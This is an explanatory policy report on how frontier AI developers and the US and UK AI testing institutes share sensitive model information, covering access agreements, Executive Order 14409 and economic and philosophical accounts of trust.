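# Trust between frontier AI developers and governments for sharing sensitive information

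## The institutes, the companies and what counts as sensitive

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Since 2023, some of them have given government testers early access to their models, along with non-public information. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up an institute to do the testing. Most of this sharing is voluntary, so it depends on each side trusting the other to keep its word.

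This kind of sharing is different from reporting an incident. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, held a workshop on both in May 2026. The workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge in more than one direction. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event.

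### Models, weights and tests

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a training process has adjusted, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. During training the program works through enormous amounts of text and, later, tasks with answers that can be scored. After each round the process changes the weights slightly to improve the next output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company or retrain it for another purpose. Testers can do a great deal without the weights by sending questions over a network to a copy of the model running on the company's machines.

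Safeguards are measures a company adds to stop its model from giving harmful help. Some are in the model's weights, because part of the training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as a filter that scans questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities from testers. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, a tester can't tell from the refusal whether it is capable of explaining. The tester needs to find out because someone may later find a way past the refusal. According to NIST's May 2026 press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason.

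A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the company saves partway through training. Companies save checkpoints regularly, partly so that a computer failure does not destroy weeks of work. Outside testers often have to start before the final version exists, so they examine a late checkpoint, and their findings may not hold exactly for the model that customers get.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the company releases it. The testers run the model through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour by hand, which is called red-teaming. They report their findings to the company, which decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. Under the voluntary arrangements in both countries, the testers advise the company but cannot veto a release.

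### Who receives the information

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind, in November 2023 during an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute moved in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that housed it. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed responsibility for the institute with the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

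Its American counterpart has had three names:

- AI Safety Institute, from November 2023, when the Biden administration created it.
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it. It stayed inside NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, as NIST (2025) announced at the time.
- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from autumn 2026.

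The last name change followed an order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name appeared on 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Documents from different years therefore use three names for the same office, called the US institute here.

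NIST's web page for the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, presents it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The institute is therefore partly an examiner of the companies that bring it models and partly their advocate. That probably makes companies more willing to talk to it, and it gives everyone else a reason to want to see the evaluation results.

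NIST reported that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. Some of its work requires no cooperation from developers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, so the institute could assess it without asking the company for access. But the most important American models are closed, and testing them depends on the developer's cooperation.

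Both institutes are small for the task, and the American one is much smaller. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by ABC News, 2026). That implies a British budget of around $80 million.

Because its budget is small, the US institute borrows expertise from the rest of the government, which affects who sees a company's information. It chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which began in November 2024. The first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Evaluators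 from any of them may join a test, so a developer that signs an agreement with one office in the Commerce Department may have specialists from several other agencies examining its model.

Three other parts of the US government now matter. The secretary of the Commerce Department sets the US institute's direction. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and its head, Sean Cairncross, has reportedly helped manage the institute since spring 2026.

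Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates a category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that agencies determine through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the NSA decides which models belong in the category after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

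The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such models before release. It assigned the design to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks. The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, only had to be consulted. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent about two years dealing mainly with NIST, a standards agency. The NSA is a different sort of partner because it is an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, and a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful for that.

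### Four kinds of sensitive information

In this report, information is sensitive if disclosing it could hurt the company commercially or legally, or could help someone do serious harm. This definition covers four quite different kinds of information.

The most familiar kind of sensitive information is commercial secrets, which include a model's design, training data, training methods and planned release date. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies that join the framework may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Even a model's existence can be a secret. The US institute has evaluated unreleased state-of-the-art models, so the officials involved knew things about the developers' plans that rivals and investors would have wanted to know.

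Hazardous findings are facts about a model's capabilities that would themselves help someone do harm. Suppose testers are working with a version of a model with reduced safeguards, and it writes out a workable method for making a virus spread more easily. The transcript is the best evidence that the model needs stronger safeguards, but it is also a set of instructions. Releasing it would endanger the public for as long as the method worked, whether or not it also hurt the company.

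Security weaknesses are flaws in the protection around a model, such as a jailbreak (a way of wording requests so that the model answers what it would normally refuse) or a gap in the defences of the computers that store the weights. The UK institute has reportedly found several serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Secrecy matters most between discovery and repair. Afterwards the company may be happy for people to hear about the flaw, although some flaws are hard to repair completely.

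The remaining kind is facts that expose the company to legal or political trouble. An internal message might show that managers went ahead with a release after staff warned of a failure. A plaintiff could use that in court, and a regulator could open an investigation. Ordinary test results can have similar effects. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests Congress may want to consider how such steps affect companies' compliance.

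When a company shares a training method, a virus recipe or a server flaw with a government, its main worry is that the information will leave the government and reach a competitor or a criminal. But if the company shares evidence of its own mistakes, it may worry that the officials who receive the evidence will act on it. A promise of confidentiality would not prevent that, so the company would need a use limit, which is a promise about what the recipient may do with the information.

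A single document can contain all four. A red-teaming report may describe an unreleased model, quote a dangerous answer, give the jailbreak that produced it and record that the company had known about the problem for a month. Whoever decides how to handle the report has to either assess each passage separately or treat the whole report as strictly as its most sensitive part.

### What each side knows and what it risks

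A company's staff know far more about its model than any outsider does, including what went into the training, how earlier checkpoints behaved and which safeguards they consider weak. Officials know more about certain threats, such as which groups are trying to obtain which weapons and how foreign intelligence services get into networks. People need both kinds of knowledge to judge accurately how dangerous a model is.

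Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A company may want to know whether its model can give more help with weapon design than textbooks do. Its staff cannot write a complete test because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and most of them lack clearance. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories can write one, but the company would learn from their questions which details the government considers decisive. If the scientists run the test themselves and share only a score, the classified details stay secret, but the company learns very little about what to fix.

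Some arrangements partly get around this. The agreements NIST announced in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, where cleared staff can ask a company's model classified questions. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies share their assessments of cyber capabilities with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to tell a company about its own product.

Once a company's information is on government computers, the company depends on the government to protect it. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. This risk is a reason to share less, even if every official involved is honest.

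Withholding information also creates risks. Testers may not know to look for a weakness that a company hasn't disclosed, and the company may release a model without the safeguard it most needed because officials left out a threat. Neither side can easily tell what the other has omitted.

### The position in December 2026

The US institute has announced agreements with five developers. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The administration completed its framework for covered frontier models in August, but the official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*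 reported five weeks later that the text was still secret. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate voluntary commitment to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A bill that would give the US institute a firmer basis in law than executive decisions provide cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to the Associated Press, the institute had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST still issues the institute's draft guidance, including a document on how to measure the extra help that AI gives its users, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The institute's public reports on how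 safely particular models perform have stopped appearing, and members of Congress began asking about them in August.

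## What trust means between a company and a state

A developer may trust a government institute to keep a jailbreak secret but doubt that it could protect a copy of the model's weights. The question of whether the company "trusts the government" is therefore too vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes a more exact form from the political theorist Russell Hardin: A trusts B to do X. For sensitive information, A is the company, B is a government body, and X is treating particular information in a stated way.

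*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. A company that shares information with officials, such as a training method, is vulnerable because it can't take the information back, whereas it can revoke a tester's access to a model.

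The definition was meant for one person trusting another within an organisation. To apply it to a company and a state, we have to decide who counts as B, the trusted party. The sensible answer is everyone who can obtain the information or give orders about it, including people the company has never met.

A government can betray a company by disclosing its information or by using that information in ways the government had agreed not to. For example, an official might pass a training method to a rival, or an agency might promise to use a red-teaming report only for testing and then base an order against the company on it. Companies often find out about disclosures because the information turns up somewhere it shouldn't be. Misuse can be harder to detect. If an intelligence agency quietly used a software flaw that a developer's model had found, the developer might never know.

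### Why a company might expect good treatment

Mayer and colleagues named three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability means skill in a particular area. An institute may have excellent biologists but poor computer security. A developer could then reasonably let it query a model over a network but refuse to send it the weights.

Benevolence means wanting to help the truster for reasons other than profit. The US institute's role as an advocate for industry may be a sign of benevolence towards developers, though an institute that cared too much about them would be a poor examiner of their models.

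Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues expected it to matter most early in a relationship, when the truster can learn about it from third parties but has seen little of the other side's goodwill. A developer that has just signed an agreement with the institute would therefore look mainly at how it had treated other companies, but after two years of working together the developer could judge from its own experience.

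Hardin explains trust in terms of interests. In a passage quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, he wrote that we trust people who value their continuing relationship with us, because that gives them a reason to take our interests seriously. This fits an institute whose testing is voluntary well, since the institute depends on developers' cooperation. If it leaks one company's secrets, it may lose access to every company's models.

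The two accounts lead to different predictions for an institute that is about to close. On Hardin's account, a developer should stop sharing because the institute's staff would soon have no relationship to protect. On the account of Mayer and colleagues, the developer could still trust the staff if it thought they had integrity. A law forcing developers to hand over their models would also give the institute less reason to please them, although it would get more information.

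The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to Hardin's account in which an employer treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves enough of their interests to keep the relationship going but ignores one that they don't know he is violating. They would not call him trustworthy if they knew. Similarly, an institute that depends on developers has more reason to avoid betrayals they would notice than ones they wouldn't. Hardin's account therefore gives a company more reassurance about public leaks than about undetected use of its information.

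### Sharing without trust

Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people can cooperate without trusting each other, for example when they have no alternative. If a law requires a company to submit its model, the company's compliance doesn't show what it expects officials to do with the model.

Penalties can also take the place of trust. If a company shares a secret only because an official who leaked it would go to prison, it is relying on the penalty. But the state that promised to keep the secret also employs the prosecutors, so the company still has to trust them to bring a case. A penalty for unauthorised leaks also doesn't help if a minister authorises the disclosure. In practice, companies rely on penalties to reduce some of the risk and on trust for the rest.

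Goodwill towards one official is different again. A company's safety staff may have known the head of an institute for years and be happy to call with bad news, but their confidence is in that person and may disappear when the person leaves. While the US institute has no permanent leader, developers can't be sure whom they will be dealing with in a year.

### Promises that a government can undo

Even if the institute's staff are competent, honest and well disposed, the company still has to consider what the government will want once it has the information. Before the company shares, officials benefit from promising discretion because the promise gets them access. Once they have the information, they may benefit more from breaking the promise. Economists call this the credible commitment problem.

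*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studied the problem in loans to the English Crown. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628.

A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, just as an institute that wants access to more models has a reason to keep developers' information confidential. North and Weingast argued that this reason weakens in a crisis. A king fighting a war for survival cares less about future loans and is more tempted to default. Officials who thought a model put the country in immediate danger might reason the same way. They might use everything the developer had told them, even if it meant that no developer would confide in them again.

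After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower. Economic historians still argue about how much of this was due to the new constitution, partly because interest rates did not fall straight away.

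The US institute rests largely on executive decisions, so a new commerce secretary can change its policies without asking Congress. Legislation would make its promises harder to undo, but not permanent. In Britain, no Parliament can pass a law that a future Parliament cannot change (UK Parliament, *Parliamentary Sovereignty*). The Institute for Government (2023) notes that this applies even to provisions designed to prevent repeal.

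American law gives a government slightly more power to bind its successors. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, the Supreme Court considered a promise by federal regulators that certain savings institutions could count an accounting item towards the capital they had to hold. Congress later changed the law, and the regulators could no longer keep the promise. In the leading opinion, Souter (1996) explained that the institutions wanted damages, not an exemption from the new law, and that the government owed them damages because it had accepted the risk that the law would change. He borrowed an example from an earlier judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow is agreeing to pay if it doesn't.

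A government could make a developer the same kind of promise and agree to pay if it later disclosed or used the information. The developer would need clear wording, since Souter also wrote that courts will not read an unstated surrender of sovereign power into a government contract. Payment might compensate the company for a lost trade secret, but it would not protect the public from leaked instructions for making a virus.

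### The decision in numbers

*Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) compared placing trust to placing a bet. In one example, a London banker committed £200,000 based on a phone call from a Norwegian shipowner. The banker knew exactly how much he could lose, had a rougher idea of what he might gain in future business, and had to judge whether the shipowner would repay.

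Let P be the chance that the other side keeps its word, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. A party that neither seeks nor avoids risk should trust the other side when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G.

Suppose sharing a secret leaves a company 10 units better off if the government keeps its promise and 990 units worse off if it doesn't. If q is the chance that the government breaks its promise, the expected gain from sharing is 10(1 − q) − 990q, or 10 − 1,000q. This is positive only when q is below 1%, so a company that thinks the government is 98% likely to keep its promise should still refuse to share.

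The threshold rises if the information is less harmful or if the company would lose something by refusing, such as a contract. If that loss is R, the company should share when q is below (G + R)/(G + L).

| Situation | Gain if the government keeps its word | Loss if it doesn't | Price of refusing | Share if the chance of betrayal is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very damaging secret | 10 | 990 | 0 | 1% |
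| Less harmful information | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Very damaging secret, some pressure to share | 10 | 990 | 40 | 5% |
| Very damaging secret, strong pressure to share | 10 | 990 | 90 | 10% |

A company can sometimes make information less harmful by removing details, but this helps only if the details matter more to a thief than to a tester. If editing a report cut both its potential loss and its benefit to a tenth of the original, the threshold would still be 1%.

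The risk also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose ten agencies receive the secret and each has an independent 0.1% chance of betraying the company. The chance that at least one does so is just under 1%, so sharing is barely worthwhile, and with an eleventh agency it would no longer be.

The risks of disclosure and use also add up. A company might face a 0.5% chance of losing 990 units through disclosure and a separate 2% chance of losing 290 through use. It would accept either risk alone for a gain of 10. With both risks, and assuming that only one can happen, its expected loss is about 1 unit. If the company was mostly worried about use, a government that offered only a better promise of confidentiality might therefore fail to persuade it.

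These numbers are invented, and real companies would struggle to estimate them. Telling a 0.5% chance of betrayal from a 2% chance is especially hard, and experience changes such estimates slowly. The calculation also counts only the company's own gains and losses. If successful sharing also brought the public a benefit of 200, the company and the public together would gain whenever the chance of betrayal was below 17.5%, but the company would still refuse at anything above 1%. This is one reason a government might penalize refusal.

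### What the government has to trust

Mayer and colleagues described trust in only one direction, so we need to apply their model again with the government as the truster. Officials who rely on a company's cooperation are also vulnerable. If the company misleads them, they may wrongly tell ministers that an AI model's safeguards are adequate, or decide not to warn the operators of power grids and hospitals.

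First, the government must believe that the model it tests is the one the company will release. A company could submit a more cautious version, or retrain the model after the tests. The two versions may also differ without any intent to deceive, if the testers worked on a late checkpoint. Officials can partly check this by repeating their tests on the public version, but by then customers are already using it.

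The government must also believe that the company isn't holding back bad results. This is harder to check, because testers may not know what to look for. An institute could ask for complete records of internal tests, but it would still have to trust the company to say which records exist.

Monitoring can damage trust. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that closely monitored employees may see the monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate when they can, which leads their supervisor to monitor them more. Something similar could happen if an institute demands more records and a company's lawyers respond by limiting what staff write down.

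### Hard cases

A company might share a very damaging secret because it fears losing government contracts. Suppose it puts the chance of betrayal at 5%. Its threshold would be 1% without the contracts, so it would refuse, but the contracts raise the threshold to 10% and it shares. Its opinion of the government is the same either way. By the definition used here, the company doesn't trust the government enough to share and does so only under pressure. It will therefore probably hand over what the contracts depend on and keep quiet about anything officials don't know to ask for.

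The boundary between trust and pressure is disputed. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book edited by Hardin, rejects the philosopher Lawrence Becker's view that trust based on interests is ultimately no different from knowledge and power, calling this an oversimplification. An institute that protects secrets because it wants to keep working with developers has a selfish motive, but the developers are still free to end the relationship, unlike a company that would lose most of its revenue by refusing.

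A different problem arises when a company trusts an institute's scientists but not the ministry above them. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* gives an everyday example. If you learn that a friend tells their sibling everything, and you distrust the sibling, you will stop telling the friend certain secrets. Similarly, if ministers can order the scientists to hand over a report, the company's decision should depend on what it expects from the ministers, even if it is right about the scientists.

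The institute's scientists can vouch for the ministry, but their assurance may give a developer little protection. Coleman distinguished an adviser, who loses only credibility if the advice is wrong, from a guarantor, who has to cover the loss. The scientists are advisers in this sense, because they can't compensate a developer for a minister's decision. The developer might still share information that the ministry would have little reason to want, such as a technical fault in a test.

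Finally, a company may trust an agency to keep a secret but not to refrain from acting on it. The NSA is a plausible example, because it both protects secrets and breaks into foreign networks. A developer whose model had found a flaw in widely used software might be confident that the NSA would not leak it, but much less confident that the agency would help get the flaw fixed rather than exploit it first.

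If an agency uses what a company told it about a flaw, whether that is a betrayal depends on what the agency promised. If it agreed only to keep the flaw secret, it hasn't broken its word, though the company may be disappointed. The company could ask to limit how the agency uses the information, but officials may have good reasons to refuse. For example, if a test showed that a model was about to help someone attack a hospital, most people would want the government to be free to act on the result.

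## What the access agreements promise

Since 2023, frontier developers and the American and British governments have announced about a dozen agreements and commitments on access to models. The British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are public and short. The American agreements are harder to judge because NIST announced them without publishing the documents, and the White House has withheld the text of the August 2026 framework.

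The public texts mostly describe what the companies will provide. They contain almost nothing about what officials may do with it, so a company that wanted a clear limit on use would have to get one in an unpublished document.

### The promises of 2023

The Biden White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to arrange internal and external testing before releasing new systems and to share information about risks with governments. Sixteen companies had joined by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. But the commitments did not entitle any government office to test a model, and a company could meet the external testing promise by hiring private experts.

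Governments took a larger role at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) as participants in a session on 2 November. In its summary of the summit, the UK government reported that these participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Governments also hoped to share test results with other countries where relevant, so companies had notice from the start that this might happen.

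Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* called this a legally non-binding deal and described the participants as signatories, but the summit document is a chair's statement, in which the host government records what it understands the participants to have agreed. A minister told the UK Parliament that countries had committed to developing state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances". Each company still had to work out with each institute which models it would share and when.

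### The American memoranda of 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of this kind is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, often without legal force. Under both, the institute would receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. With access after release, testers can check that customers got the same model that was tested before release.

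NIST did not give a minimum period for access before release. A company could hand over a model two months or two days before launch, and either would fit the public description. NIST also did not explain what makes a model "major", which matters because companies release many updates between their big launches.

The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring capabilities and reducing risks. The institute intended to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements, so OpenAI and Anthropic knew a second government would probably be involved. Both companies welcomed the arrangement. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped other countries would build on it, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*.

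The announcement leaves out most of what a cautious company lawyer would look for. NIST did not say who else in government could see the companies' information, whether any of the terms were legally binding, or how either side could end the arrangement. The memoranda themselves may well cover these points.

### The British memoranda

In April 2024, the UK and the US signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes. It is separate from the British government's agreements with companies, and no AI company was a party to it. In an early example of the cooperation, reported by FedScoop, the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute. The two governments renewed the partnership in 2025 as part of a wider technology deal. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the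 United States of America* and the UK, they agreed that the institutes would exchange staff and work towards best practices in measurement.

The published British memoranda with companies all date from 2025. Each covers much more than safety, including the use of AI in public services, so each short document treats the company both as a possible supplier to the state and as a subject of the state's tests.

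Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest agreement on 13 February 2025. That agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), has one sentence on the UK institute's work, which states that Anthropic and the government will continue their research collaboration, through Anthropic's existing partnership with the institute, to understand and reduce the security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to giving access to any model before release.

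OpenAI's memorandum followed on 21 July 2025, and its wording is looser. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to collaborate on understanding capabilities and security risks. This collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, so OpenAI could decline to set one up without breaking the agreement.

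Google DeepMind promised more in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which the UK government published on 11 December. The company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchange technical information about signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum does not define priority access, which could mean seeing a model earlier than other outsiders or examining it more closely.

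This is also the only one of the three with a clause on handling data. The clause requires both sides to follow privacy law and bars them from exchanging personal data without a separate agreement. A training method or a list of weak safeguards would normally contain no information about identifiable people, so the clause does little for the information a developer most wants to protect.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. They are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they do not affect any separate contract between the parties. A company and the institute could therefore have an unpublished confidentiality contract.

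Some understanding of this kind probably existed earlier, because testing began before the memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's partnership with the institute to November 2023, two years before the memorandum. It also announces a separate research memorandum, under which the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute. The work includes monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, and studying AI's effects on the economy. The two sides plan to publish jointly, so they will have to agree on which findings are safe to release.

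Microsoft announced its agreements with the UK institute and its American counterpart at the same time. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the UK agreement covers research on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. UK AISI's own notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is only a few sentences long and has no terms on access or confidentiality.

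Andy Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026 broke up the department that had agreed the three published memoranda. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months, probably until late 2028, and the other two have no end date. None is binding, so their future depends on whether the ministers who took over the work choose to continue it.

### The renegotiated American agreements

The US institute's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026, cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and research. NIST said in the announcement that the institute had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. This changed the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed with the previous administration. NIST has not published a comparison of the old and new terms.

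The stated aims did change. In 2024 NIST emphasised the science of AI safety, and in 2026 it added that the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". An official with that aim might want to know how far ahead an American company is, which has little to do with whether its safeguards work. NIST also described the new agreements as flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility helps testers when a model has an unexpected ability, but may make it harder for a company to know in advance what it has agreed to.

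Microsoft's account of its agreement is mostly about methods. The company and NIST will develop datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, which deliberately look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. The institute can therefore test Microsoft's models and also learn from the company how to test other companies' models.

The agreements name the institute as the companies' partner, but its place in government has become less clear. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising the institute's staff. A developer that negotiated with the Commerce Department might want to ask whether its test results also go to the White House.

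### Executive Order 14409, section 3

The most detailed public text on access is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to carry out its instructions and does not require companies to do anything.

Clause (a) deals with the classified threshold for covered frontier models, which concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing dangerous biological viruses but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

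The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the clause because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No expert outside government is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in government-funded research centres that don't take money from developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

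The NSA may classify a model under this part of the order whether or not its developer agrees, and in that sense Breaking Defense (2026) was right to argue that companies can't opt out. But the clause doesn't let the NSA demand an unreleased model, so the agency would normally need the developer's help to test one before launch. Under section 3, a company whose model passes the threshold can still decline to share it.

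Clause (b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Each of its three parts describes something developers "would be able to" do.

Under part (i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. Developers need this option because they may not know where the classified threshold lies. But to ask, a developer has to reveal that the model exists and probably something about what it can do. The order lists protections for part (ii), which deals with access to models, but has no equivalent list for these earlier inquiries.

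Part (ii) lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Public release can come later, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company plans to give a model to some banks and hospitals on 31 March and to the public on 14 April, the government could have it from 1 March, 30 days before the banks and hospitals and 44 days before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered access for only three days would still be within the order.

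This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements of six kinds, which the text in the Federal Register lists without defining:

- Confidentiality.
- Cybersecurity.
- Insider risk, meaning the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model.
- Protection of intellectual property.
- Use.
- Nondisclosure.

The word "use" is the only reference to anything like a use limit in the public texts described here, and it could be read as covering only the use of intellectual property. The order leaves questions about use to the framework, such as whether officials may exploit a software flaw they find while testing a model.

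The NSA also wants models for its own work. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that access could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or obtaining one to test the security of classified networks. An agency that received a model for a 30-day review and also wanted it as a customer would need separate terms for each purpose.

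Part (iii) lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access. The aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In the order, Trump also told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so these organisations are plausible partners. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for who decides if the developer and the government disagree. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria.

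Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. It does not ban such requirements generally, because it applies only to "this section", and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. In the same month, the administration used one of those powers to place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and worked with the company on their security before they became available again, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

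Section 5 also contains a standard disclaimer that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the six protections alone and would need to rely on a contract or another law.

### What is known of the August 2026 framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework had met its deadline two days earlier. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text. Staff from the four companies, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms attended a briefing on 4 August.

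Nearly everything public about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who knew about that briefing. The published accounts agree on the main points, though they may share some sources.

The framework covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. "National security" sounds broader than the cyber threshold in the order, and it isn't clear how the two relate. Open-weight models are outside the framework, which includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

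Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this was already roughly the practice in July. Submitting late makes the results more reliable, because reviewers see almost the same model that customers will get. It also lets the company keep its plans private for longer. But if reviewers found a serious problem, the company would have little time to fix it before the launch date.

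Officials from several offices in the administration will review the models. The public accounts don't name the offices, so outsiders can't tell how large a role the US institute will have.

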